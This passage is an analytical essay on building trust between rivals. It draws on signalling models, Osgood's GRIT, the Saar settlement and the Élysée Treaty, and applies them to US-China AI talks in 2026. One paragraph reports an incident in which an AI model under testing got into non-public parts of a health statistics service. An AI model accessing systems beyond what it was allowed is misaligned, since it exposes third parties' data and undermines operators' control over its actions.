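If the rival makes a gesture that gives nothing up, such as a warm speech, and both types would make it with probability 0.9, trust afterwards is 0.36/0.90, which is still 0.4. The change in trust depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not their size. For trust to rise from 0.4 to two-thirds, a trustworthy rival must be at least three times as likely as an exploiter to make the concession.

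The ratio could be that high if trustworthy sides are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Kydd (2000) shows that two trustworthy sides can reassure each other under this condition. Both types lose if a rival exploits them, but an untrustworthy side that cooperates also gives up what it would gain by cheating, so it has an extra reason to refuse.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) present Kydd's model as a two-round game in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. The first round is a version of the second scaled by k, so the players can test each other before the main bargain. Let p be each side's initial trust, and suppose a trustworthy side has the usual payoffs (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), while an exploiter has the same payoffs with R and T swapped.

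If only trustworthy sides cooperate in the first round, everyone knows by the second round who is who. For a trustworthy side, cooperating first gains k now and 2 later if the other side is trustworthy, and loses 2k if it is not. It takes the risk when

p(k + 2) ≥ 2(1 − p)k.

An exploiter could pretend to be trustworthy and cheat in the second round, which would gain it 2 if the other side is trustworthy. But pretending costs it k now against a trustworthy side and 2k against another exploiter. It doesn't bother to pretend when

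pk + 2(1 − p)k ≥ 2p.

Together the two conditions give the sizes of first step that separate one type from the other:

2p / (2 − p) ≤ k ≤ 2p / (2 − 3p).

| Trust at the start | Smallest step an exploiter would refuse | Largest step a trustworthy side would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% of the main bargain | 100% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 29% |

However low trust is, some step works, but the right step gets smaller as trust falls, and so does the room for error. When trust is 0.2, offering 20% of the main bargain shows little, because an exploiter might do the same, and a government would find offering 30% too dangerous.

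Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, almost all undergraduates at Purdue University. They told each player the chance that the other player was trustworthy, which was one-third, a half or two-thirds, and varied the stakes of the first round from 20% to 200% of those in the second. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. Cooperating at higher stakes was therefore stronger evidence that a player was trustworthy, but fewer players did it. Trustworthy pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate, as Kydd's model predicts.

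The students still cooperated much less than the model predicts. When trust started at one-third, between 60% and 80% of trustworthy pairs ended up in conflict even after middling first rounds. Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for foreign ministers, but they also had an easier task, because they knew the odds that the other player was trustworthy and ministers don't.

### Osgood's small steps

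The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical method in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, usually expanded as "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction". One side takes a small conciliatory step on its own, after announcing it and inviting the other to respond. It takes bigger risks only as the other side responds, but continues its steps for a considerable time even without an immediate reply. The steps should cover different fields, such as science, trade and arms, and the opponent should not be able to predict the next one. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, prints six of his rules.

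President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced in a speech that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. Within ten days of the speech the two countries had agreed on a hotline, and a treaty banning tests above ground soon followed. By autumn the exchange was stalling. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni blamed the approaching election year and objections from allies, especially West Germany. He also pointed out that the Soviets had begun offering their own initiatives, which pressed the United States to keep responding.

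It is unclear whether Kennedy got the idea from Osgood. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* says Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and his papers list a copy. But McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said that he heard of GRIT only much later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech.

Osgood wanted each step to be small enough that the side taking it would be safe if the other cheated. By Kydd's reasoning, a step that is too safe is uninformative. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, whom the arms-control researcher Sarah Bidgood cites in her work on GRIT, similarly objects that a rival may return small favours but still cheat when more is at stake. Osgood's plan to raise the risk as the other side responds partly answers this, since later steps test the rival at higher stakes. The 1963 exchange never got that far, and neither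 side gave up anything it could not resume.

### What the Saar revealed about France and Germany

By this test, France's acceptance of the Saar vote was fairly weak evidence of good intentions, because even a France that wanted to exploit Germany might well have done the same. Two-thirds of voters had rejected a plan that France supported. Trade union leaders had warned that an attempt to ban the pro-German parties would bring a general strike and serious disorder. France could lawfully have sent troops to keep order, but doing so would have started a quarrel with West Germany and embarrassed France's allies. France also received coal and a canal in return for leaving.

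If a trustworthy France would have accepted the result of the vote with probability 0.9 and an exploitative one with probability 0.6, German trust of 0.4 would rise only to 0.36/0.72, or 0.5. These probabilities are guesses, but a likelihood ratio as high as three is hard to justify when holding on to the Saar would have done France so much harm. Letting the pro-German parties campaign before the vote was probably better evidence, because France could have kept them banned while it still had a chance of keeping its position.

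Adenauer's early concessions vary in how strongly they indicate peaceful intent. Joining the Ruhr Authority in 1949 ended most of the dismantling of German factories, so a Germany with hostile plans would have joined too. The arms limits of 1954 also came with a reward, but they are better evidence because a Germany that planned to threaten France would have had more to lose than a peaceful one from inspectors and a French veto over the size of its army.

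Adenauer's signature on the Saar statute is weak evidence of his intent, because West Germany gained sovereignty in return and the referendum gave it a way out. His support for the statute in 1955 is stronger evidence, because West Germany was by then sovereign and he could have said nothing while the Saarlanders voted it down. Some British diplomats still doubted him. *Das Saarland zwischen Frankreich, Deutschland und Europa* quotes an August 1955 report in which one of them qualified Bonn's wish to see the statute approved with "if such it is". The day after the vote, Adenauer's senior diplomat, Walter Hallstein, told a British official he agreed that a Saar government demanding immediate union with West Germany would embarrass Bonn, given Adenauer's position. That suggests the support was real, though Hallstein had reason to say so to a British official.

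The settlement probably did more for Franco-German relations by ending the quarrel than by revealing anyone's intentions. West Germany cared most about the territory, and France cared most about coal and freight costs, so each could give the other what it wanted. The common market in coal and steel made this easier because French steelmakers could buy Saar coal under the same rules whichever country the mines were in.

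### Distillation and Taiwan

The United States and China have disputes that could wreck an agreement on AI, though they have no equivalent of the Saar. One dispute is over distillation, the training of an AI model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

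In a longer reply on 9 September, China's commerce ministry said that distillation is a common and neutral technique, that American companies use it too, and that some have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports that the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese companies. The ministry added that China was still willing to hold the planned government talks on AI.

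Washington and Beijing disagree about whether distillation shows bad intent. If it is normal business, trustworthy and untrustworthy companies are equally likely to do it, so it is no evidence of bad intent, but if it is theft, it is strong evidence. The Chinese point about American companies has some merit, but most Chinese models are open, whereas the leading American companies try to stop competitors from copying theirs. Until the two governments agree on which uses are acceptable, each can break the other's rules while believing it has followed its own.

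Taiwan is a more dangerous dispute. China claims the self-governing island and has not ruled out taking it by force, and the United States sells it weapons. The manufacturer TSMC also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments on the May 2026 summit, Aidan Powers-Riggs argues that Trump cannot reduce American support for Taiwan without endangering America's AI plans. Beijing was holding up purchases of the Nvidia chips that Washington had cleared, and Powers-Riggs thinks dependence on Taiwan makes the deal harder for Chinese leaders to accept.

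The United States and China cannot settle Taiwan's status the way France and Germany settled the Saar's. France governed the Saar and could hand it over, but the United States does not govern Taiwan. The Saarlanders also voted on their future, whereas Beijing rejects the idea that Taiwan's people may choose independence. Feifei Hung, writing in the same collection, complains that Washington uses arms sales to Taiwan as a bargaining chip in talks where Taiwan has no seat. The common market made control of the Saar's coal less important, while the race to build AI makes Taiwan's factories more valuable to both Washington and Beijing.

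### Steps that would show good intent on AI

Trump and Xi have made many friendly gestures toward each other. When Trump arrived in Shenzhen in November, Xi met him at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks that starting with easy subjects such as farm trade can build mutual trust. Starting there may keep the talks pleasant, but a government that planned to cheat on AI would also buy soybeans and meet a visiting leader at the airport, so neither act should much change anyone's estimate of whether it will cheat.

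No study appears to have measured which steps trustworthy and untrustworthy AI powers would take, so the judgments in this table are inferences from Kydd's model.

| Step | Would an exploiter avoid it? | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing general methods for safety tests | Probably not, since it gives up little | Some hints about how to pass the tests |
| Disclosing a serious incident before outsiders find it | Often, because it invites blame and new restrictions | A security weakness, if the report is too detailed |
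| Admitting outside testers to an unreleased model | Yes, if it is hiding dangerous abilities | What the model can do, and answers that a rival could use for distillation |
| Letting inspectors count the chips in large data centres | Yes, if it plans to train models in secret | Total computing power and the sites an enemy might attack |
| Holding back a finished model for safety reasons | Yes, because it gives up part of a lead | Very little, but outsiders may not believe the model was ready |

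The steps that reveal the most about intentions also tend to expose the most secrets, because a cheat's plans and an honest developer's secrets are often kept in the same place. Disclosing incidents is a partial exception, because a government or company can describe what an AI system did and how much harm it caused without explaining how to repeat it. But the disclosure has to be voluntary and early, since admitting to something that journalists are about to publish proves little. A side could also report minor accidents to distract from a major one.

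Outside testing is harder to make safe. Testers could work on the developer's own computers, with a cap on the number of questions they ask, so that they could not collect enough answers to train a copy. Almost anyone would open up a two-year-old model, so doing so would reveal little about intent, while the newest model may be too valuable to risk. A recent model that is not the best would be nearer the middle range where a concession is informative. Since trust between Washington and Beijing is low, that range may be narrow.

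### Does AI cooperation have to wait?

France and West Germany signed the ECSC treaty in April 1951 without first settling the status of the Saar. Adenauer wrote to Schuman at the time that his signature did not mean he recognised the Saar's current status, and Schuman accepted this. The High Authority started work the next year with the question still open. A similar reservation would let the United States and China cooperate on AI without either changing its position on Taiwan.

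The United States and China have already made a start. The incident channel and the promise of better communication about AI risks came while they were fighting over chips and distillation, under a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027. Beijing also has reasons to cooperate that do not depend on Taiwan. Lizzi Lee writes in the DigiChina collection that Beijing worries about American companies building powerful hacking systems and denying China access to them, which would leave Chinese networks exposed.

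But the Saar also shows how an open dispute can affect other agreements. In 1954 settling it became one of the conditions for West German sovereignty, and the Paris Agreements might have failed over it. Either AI power could set a similar condition. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military meetings with the United States and suspended climate talks, even though both governments said they had a common interest in climate.

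France and West Germany also had less to fear from leaving their dispute open, because neither was likely to fight over the Saar and both depended on American protection. A war over Taiwan would probably end any AI agreement that required inspectors or shared testing. A modest agreement to warn each other about accidents would have the best chance of surviving a crisis. It would also be most useful then, since either government might mistake a runaway AI system for an attack.

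## Regular government meetings fixed by treaty

The ECSC tied France and West Germany together in coal and steel, and the Saar settlement ended their worst quarrel, but neither gave the two governments an ongoing reason to talk about anything else. By 1963, de Gaulle and Adenauer were both old and wanted to bind their successors to the new relationship. The Élysée Treaty did this mainly by setting how often the two governments had to meet.

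### The treaty's calendar

The treaty set these minimum intervals:

| Who had to meet | How often, at least |
|---|---|
| French president and West German chancellor | Twice a year |
| Foreign ministers | Every three months |
| Senior diplomats for political, economic and cultural affairs | Every month |
| Defence ministers | Every three months |
| French education minister and a German counterpart | Every three months |
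| Chiefs of staff of the armed forces | Every two months |
| Heads of youth policy | Every two months |

Together these come to at least 38 meetings a year. The foreign ministers were responsible for the whole programme, and each country set up a commission of officials from several ministries to coordinate it.

The two governments also had to consult each other before any decision on an important question of foreign policy. They were to reach similar positions "as much as possible", so each remained free to take a different position after consulting. The legal scholar Martin Sattler considers this duty to consult the core of the treaty, according to Ulrich Krotz's *Structure as Process*. But the treaty set no penalty for failing to consult or for missing a meeting, and no court could rule on either. It provided for absences only in the case of the chiefs of staff, whose deputies had to attend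 if they could not.

Krotz describes the Élysée Treaty as a treaty of procedure rather than substance. It set some goals, such as joint weapons projects, more teaching of each other's language and a youth office, but left the outcomes on foreign policy to the meetings.

### The preamble and de Gaulle's disappointment

De Gaulle hoped the treaty would make West Germany less reliant on the United States. Eight days before the signing, he had vetoed Britain's entry to the European Economic Community, the wider common market of the six ECSC countries. The treaty did not mention the United States, Britain or NATO. President Kennedy complained to the West German ambassador, and many politicians in Bonn shared Kennedy's worry.

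The West German parliament, the Bundestag, approved the treaty in May 1963 but added a preamble calling for close ties with the United States, military integration in NATO, British membership of the common market and freer world trade. The preamble left all the scheduled meetings in place but removed the purpose de Gaulle had intended for them. That summer he remarked that treaties, like girls and roses, last as long as they last. In 1965 he told his aides that the Germans had been his greatest hope and were now his "greatest disappointment".

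Adenauer had given the Bundestag a say by insisting on a formal treaty. An informal agreement would not have needed parliament's approval, but a later chancellor could have dropped it more easily.

The duty to consult did not work much better. Ludwig Erhard, who replaced Adenauer in October 1963, cared more about relations with Washington. In January 1964 France recognised communist China without consulting Bonn, and in 1966 de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's military command. If the aim was a common foreign policy, the treaty had failed within three years.

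The summits went on anyway. By Krotz's numbering, the first took place in July 1963, the fifth in January 1965, the fiftieth in November 1987 and the seventy-second at the end of November 1998. The last three totals are each one more than the treaty's minimum of two a year would have produced. The governments therefore kept up with that minimum even while de Gaulle and Erhard were at odds, though the number of meetings doesn't show how useful they were.

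### Why the meetings survived bad relations

Krotz argues that regular contact between ministries kept France and Germany together when their leaders did not get on. This contact worked partly through the preparation for summits. About two months before a summit, each government asked its ministries what they wanted to raise. The chancellor approved the German list, and the secretary-general of the French president's office oversaw the French one. Officials from the two countries then consulted each other. About two weeks before the summit, the foreign ministries received the final lists and reviewed the position each side would take.

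The summits lasted two days. Ministers met their counterparts while the leaders held their own talks, and everyone then reported to a joint session. If the leaders could not solve a problem, they could give it to a working group of French and German officials and return to it at a later summit. In 1998, for example, they set up a group on what Germany's planned exit from nuclear power would mean for France.

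The regular meetings gave French and German officials deadlines and made the other country's concerns part of many officials' ordinary work. Julius Friend, whom Krotz quotes, observed that the fixed schedule also stopped new leaders from putting off meetings with their counterparts.

The same people also dealt with each other for years. From the late 1980s, the two countries exchanged diplomats for a year at a time, and a German could end up negotiating for France. Krotz thinks that such people were less likely to misunderstand each other, and that some came to judge problems from a shared Franco-German point of view. He also argues that frequent summits created pressure to announce something new, because people had come to expect results.

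Changes of government tested this system several times. In 1978 the political scientist Gilbert Ziebura asked what would remain of the relationship if the left won in France and the Christian Democrats won in West Germany. Both had happened by 1982. The socialist François Mitterrand and the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl then worked together for more than twelve years, and Ziebura counted about 80 meetings between them by 1989. France also had three periods when the president and prime minister came from opposing camps, and none caused a rupture. Cooperation continued even when leaders disliked each other, though Krotz adds that basic disagreements remained even when they were friends.

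Ziebura's other figures deserve less confidence. He estimated, for example, that the foreign ministers Hans-Dietrich Genscher and Claude Cheysson spoke by phone about a thousand times between 1982 and 1984, which would be nearly once a day.

The evidence for Krotz's explanation has gaps. He does not compare France and Germany with a similar pair of countries that had no such treaty. Much of his testimony comes from politicians and diplomats who had worked on the relationship, often speaking at its anniversaries, when they had reason to praise it. French and German ministers also met constantly in the European Community, so they would have stayed in touch without the treaty. And after 1963 the two countries had no dispute as serious as the one over the Saar, let alone one as serious as the dispute over Taiwan. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that scheduled meetings made the two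 governments less likely to neglect their relationship. It is much weaker on whether the meetings could have kept them cooperating if they had wanted to stop.

### What later governments added

In 1967 each country appointed a coordinator for Franco-German cooperation. The governments chose respected people who had usually finished their careers and could speak independently of any ministry. The coordinators reported on progress and looked for subjects that the ministries had missed. They proposed the environmental council that the foreign ministers set up in 1989.

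In January 1988 the two governments added councils for defence and for economics to the treaty. The defence council brought the leaders together with their foreign and defence ministers and top military officers. It had a secretariat, a commission and working groups on subjects from arms cooperation to satellite reconnaissance. The economic council was to meet four times a year and discuss each country's budget before its parliament adopted it.

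West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, feared that the economic council would threaten its independence, since its president was to be a member. The governments settled the matter by agreeing that the council's decisions would not bind the bank's president. This let a legally independent body join the talks without having to accept their results. A similar arrangement might suit a national AI testing institute.

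The summits kept growing. At first only a few ministers went with the leaders, but by the late 1980s nearly all members of both cabinets attended. About 180 people from Germany and 250 from France took part in the 1998 summit in Potsdam.

After Chancellor Gerhard Schröder and President Jacques Chirac quarrelled over voting rights at the European Union's Nice summit in December 2000, they responded by meeting more often. At Blaesheim, near Strasbourg, they agreed to hold informal talks every six to eight weeks and to have their foreign ministers meet every four weeks. In 2003, for the treaty's fortieth anniversary, the two governments renamed the summits the Franco-German Ministerial Council and each appointed a secretary-general to prepare them.

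The 2019 Treaty of Aachen changed the schedule again. It requires the two governments to hold a joint meeting at least once a year, whereas the 1963 treaty required the leaders to meet at least twice a year. But it also requires a minister from one country to attend a cabinet meeting of the other at least once a quarter. By 2019 the two governments had so much other contact that the large summits mattered less.

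### What meetings cannot do

These meetings have not given France and Germany the same foreign policy. Philip Gordon, a European security specialist whom Krotz quotes, thought the two countries cooperated militarily despite important differences in outlook. Krotz adds that the treaty's ambitions made these differences more disappointing. Its text implied that France and Germany would work out common positions on nearly everything, so people treated ordinary disagreements as failures.

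Regular meetings did not even guarantee that each side would warn the other. Kohl and Mitterrand met in Bonn for the fifty-fourth Franco-German summit at the start of November 1989. On 28 November, Kohl presented a ten-point plan for German unity to the Bundestag without telling Mitterrand beforehand, although the duty to consult was meant to cover this kind of decision. More recently, nine years of meetings did not prevent the failure of the joint fighter jet project.

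### How often rivals need to meet

In the trust model, a meeting gives each side a chance to learn about the other and to respond if the other has cheated, but it does not change any of the four payoffs. The interval between meetings matters because a side that cheats can profit until somebody notices.

Suppose that an exploiter, for whom R = 3, T = 4 and P = 2, considers cheating just after a meeting. The other side finds out at the next meeting, k months later, and stops cooperating for good. Cheating therefore brings T for k months and P from then on, while keeping the bargain brings R every month. Let each month count δ times as much as the month before it. Keeping the bargain is at least as good when

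R ≥ (1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP,

which becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 1/2.

| How much each month counts relative to the one before | Longest workable gap between meetings |
|---|---|
| 95% | 13 months |
| 90% | 6 months |
| 80% | 3 months |

An annual meeting may be enough to keep a government honest if it expects the relationship to last for decades, because it will give the future a lot of weight. A government that thinks the AI race could be over in a few years will give the future less weight and would need to expect a meeting every few months. The French and German foreign ministers had to meet that often, though the AI race is moving much faster than anything they had to discuss.

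The calculation generously assumes that officials discover cheating at their next meeting. If they can lie to each other, they might meet every week and learn nothing. Regular meetings therefore can't replace verification, but without them nobody would be responsible for asking about a suspicious result.

### Official American and Chinese talks on AI

Official talks on AI between the United States and China go back to November 2023, when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, as Fudan University notes. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions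 on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

Americans later complained that the delegations were mismatched. Washington had sent specialists in technology policy, while Beijing had sent mainly diplomats who handled relations with the United States. These diplomats could explain China's position but were poorly placed to compare ways of testing AI models. Beijing's choice of delegates also suggests that it saw the talks as part of its general relationship with Washington, while the Americans wanted a technical discussion.

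Officials discussed a second round that summer, but it never happened. The main result of the Biden period was the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi themselves issued in Lima on 16 November 2024. They did not create a body to follow up on it.

The talks then lapsed until 2026. When Trump visited Beijing that May, he and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* adds that at the state dinner on 14 May, Trump invited Xi to the White House on 24 September. That date gave officials a deadline, much as a Franco-German summit would have. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said the first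 AI talks under Trump would probably take place shortly before Xi's visit.

The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, three days before the visit began. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, were there to prepare for the summit, and eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that they discussed a channel for AI concerns. This was part of a round of trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the alert system there and that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept.

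The American and Chinese governments each published their own version of their AI agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both versions include a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. But the next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also gives November as the date of the next round.

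The two versions use different names for the dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be harmless, but it shows that the two governments can announce the same agreement without agreeing on a common text, which is a poor start for a channel through which they will have to describe urgent and technical events.

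### What happened in November

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to cover exchanging testing methods, keeping human judgement in command of AI, and preventing misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to move the dialogue forward, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He did not give a date for a separate session.

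A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public document yet explained which incidents would qualify for the channel, who would staff it, or what the other side should do after an alert. China's summary did not list the subjects Bessent had named. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

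An accident that OpenAI disclosed shows why the threshold matters. In June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of the company's models got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed personal records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to report, and Beijing might have discovered it first and taken it for espionage. The September agreement gives neither government guidance for such a case.

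Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from that interview. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" may start without a human. The first would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not if an officer had ordered the mission.

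The Chinese account is vaguer and doesn't mention a military agreement. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Xiong also reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and that Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence".

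If Bessent's account is right, the new agreement goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments published the 2024 statement, while the evidence for the new agreement is an American minister's description of a private conversation. Like the earlier statement, the agreement mostly requires things that both armies would want anyway, so it reveals little about either government's intentions.

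Neither government appears to have announced that the promised November session took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the next round as set for that month. Officials may have met privately, and Washington may regard the Shenzhen summit as the exchange it had promised, but nobody has published a list of participants, an agenda or results. There is also no public sign that anyone has named staff for the incident channel or tested it.

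Abiri's main argument is that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would be a step towards that, but comparing methods is much easier than agreeing on a minimum standard.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that they will probably decide on a set of tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there. Neither government has named an AI item for the agenda. Because the truce is due to expire on 10 January, AI could easily get only a few minutes.

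### The two designs compared

| | France and Germany | United States and China on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | A ratified treaty, with no penalty for breaking it | Two separately worded announcements |
| Frequency | At least 38 meetings a year under the 1963 text | Two publicly confirmed rounds of talks since May 2024, 28 months apart |
| Ministries | Foreign affairs, defence, education and youth at first, and nearly all by the late 1980s | Diplomats and White House staff led in 2024, and economic officials in 2026 |
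| Dependence on leaders | Officials meet whoever is in power | The 2026 steps have followed the timetable of Trump and Xi's meetings |
| A missed meeting | The duty to meet continues, and the press notices | No rule requires a replacement |

The legal duty is probably the least important of these differences. When France recognised China without consulting Bonn, nobody could have taken it to court. The treaty made the regular meetings harder to abandon quietly, but the ministries kept them going. An American treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which could attach conditions as the Bundestag did.

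Dependence on leaders is a more serious weakness. The 2026 talks have moved quickly because Trump and Xi planned four meetings in a year, and officials had to produce something for each one. Few pairs of leaders will meet so often. Regular meetings between the United States and China have also lapsed before. From 2009 to 2016 the two governments held a yearly Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which covered many ministries. Trump and Xi replaced it in 2017 with four narrower dialogues, which lapsed within about two years. This counts against the idea that officials who meet every year will keep a relationship going by habit. Yearly meetings may not be enough without daily work between the ministries, or the habit may form only between governments that already want to cooperate.

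The choice of ministries also affects what the talks can achieve. Bessent and He are similar in rank, which addresses part of the complaint about Geneva. But both are mainly economic negotiators, and the people who would recognise a dangerous AI incident work in testing institutes, intelligence agencies and companies. The French and West German chiefs of staff met every two months, so the people who understood military matters knew each other. The public record of the AI dialogue contains no similar meetings between specialists.

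When France and Germany miss a scheduled meeting, they tend to make up for it. In October 2022 they postponed a ministerial council while arguing about energy and defence. Macron and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had lunch in Paris on the day it had been due, and the full council met the following January. The United States and China more often cancel meetings as a punishment or protest. China called off military talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and in February 2023 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put off a trip to Beijing because a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. He went in June, but the delay came during just the kind of crisis in which the two governments most needed to talk.

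A fixed calendar would not stop either government from walking out, and it would give each more meetings to cancel. Two features of the Franco-German system could reduce the harm. A deputy must attend when a principal can't, which would let technical officials keep meeting while ministers were not speaking. Each capital also has a named coordinator whose job is to notice what has lapsed. Washington and Beijing could add both features, along with a meeting every three months, to the action plan they agreed on in Shenzhen without conceding anything on chips or Taiwan.

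The United States and China could copy less of what France and Germany did between meetings. French and German diplomats could work in each other's ministries because their countries were allies and had few secrets that a visiting colleague could use to seriously harm them. Neither Washington nor Beijing would give the other's officials a desk in an office that handles AI security. Their officials would have to get to know each other in formal meetings, with interpreters and prepared statements, so familiarity would develop much more slowly and might not develop at all.

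## Youth exchanges, twin towns and scientific contacts

Officials in Paris and Bonn met regularly because a treaty required it. Most other contacts between French and German people began before the treaty, and in the late 1940s they depended on a few clergymen, former resistance fighters and mayors.

### Priests, mayors and twin towns

In 1945 Jean du Rivau, a French Jesuit and army chaplain in occupied Germany, set up an office that published magazines about each country for readers in the other and brought young people together. *Young leaders in processes of reconciliation and friendship politics* (Vion, 2013) lists it first among Franco-German bodies, ahead of a cultural institute that opened in Ludwigsburg in 1948. Moral Re-Armament, a Christian movement, brought about 3,000 Germans and 2,000 French people to its centre at Caux in Switzerland between 1946 and 1950. Many were politicians,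 industrialists or trade unionists. The strategist Edward Luttwak, who studied the Caux meetings in the 1990s, concluded that the movement made the Schuman Plan easier to carry out but did not invent it.

Ludwigsburg and Montbéliard formed the first Franco-German town partnership in 1950. Montbéliard's mayor, Lucien Tharradin, had survived the Buchenwald concentration camp. Vion also credits a new generation of young German mayors, and an international union of mayors that Swiss intellectuals supported, with helping to start such partnerships. In a typical partnership, a committee of residents arranges visits, school exchanges and sports matches, and visitors stay with local families. France and Germany now have about 2,000 such partnerships. According to Baasner in *Five years of the Franco-German Future Programme (Zukunftswerk)*, they still have wide support, though some have "fallen asleep".

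### The Youth Office and the textbook

The Élysée Treaty provided for a joint body to help young people meet, and the two governments founded it as the Franco-German Youth Office in July 1963. Baumann (2013) describes heated debates beforehand, especially in West Germany. That summer the Office brought a few dozen French and German people to Verdun, the site of one of the longest battles of the First World War.

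The Office (FGYO in English) mostly funds exchanges that other people run. Schools, sports clubs and town committees design a project with a partner in the other country, and the partner hosting the first visit applies on behalf of both at least three months ahead. Afterwards they send in a report, accounts and a signed list of participants. The main condition is reciprocity. The Office won't fund a class trip unless the other class makes a return visit, which prevents one country from doing all the hosting.

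The French and German governments pay equal shares of the Franco-German Youth Office (FGYO) budget, which was about €35 million in 2024. FGYO counts more than 10 million participants in 400,000 programmes since 1963. In 2023 about 188,000 people took part on a budget of €38.5 million, or roughly €205 each.

The joint history textbook was a result of reconciliation rather than a cause, since it appeared more than forty years after the Élysée Treaty. French and German pupils proposed it at a youth parliament in Berlin in January 2003, and the first volume came out in 2006, with the same content in both languages. Publishers had sold about 80,000 copies in each country by 2008, but most schools kept their own books. The joint one was hard to fit into the French national curriculum and those of the sixteen German states, so teachers used it mainly in bilingual classes.

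### Publicly funded, privately run

In *Parapublic Underpinnings of International Relations*, Krotz (2007) uses the term "parapublic" for youth and educational exchanges, town and regional partnerships, and the many institutes and associations concerned with Franco-German affairs. Participants do not represent their governments, but the governments pay for or organise so much of the activity that it would barely exist without government support.

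He finds that these ties provide money and organisation for joint projects, train people who later staff public offices, and shape what both publics regard as normal. Many young participants now find it absurd that their grandparents spoke of a "hereditary enmity" between the two countries.

Krotz acknowledges that the exchanges affect policy very indirectly and have not created a shared Franco-German public debate or removed the cultural differences between the two societies. He thinks that even medium-sized countries need "massive and multifaceted" contacts to get results, and that domestic politics must at least leave those contacts room to grow.

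### Does contact change attitudes?

The usual case for exchanges comes from the American psychologist Gordon Allport. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), he argued that contact reduces prejudice when people meet as equals, cooperate towards a common goal and have the support of the authorities. A Youth Office project comes fairly close to meeting these conditions.

Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp tested whether contact between groups reduces prejudice in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006). They combined 515 studies, covering 713 samples and about 250,000 people in 38 countries. In 94% of the samples, people with more contact were less prejudiced. The average correlation was about −0.21, so differences in contact accounted for between 4% and 5% of the differences in prejudice. The correlation was −0.29 where organisers had designed the meetings to meet Allport's conditions,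 and −0.20 elsewhere.

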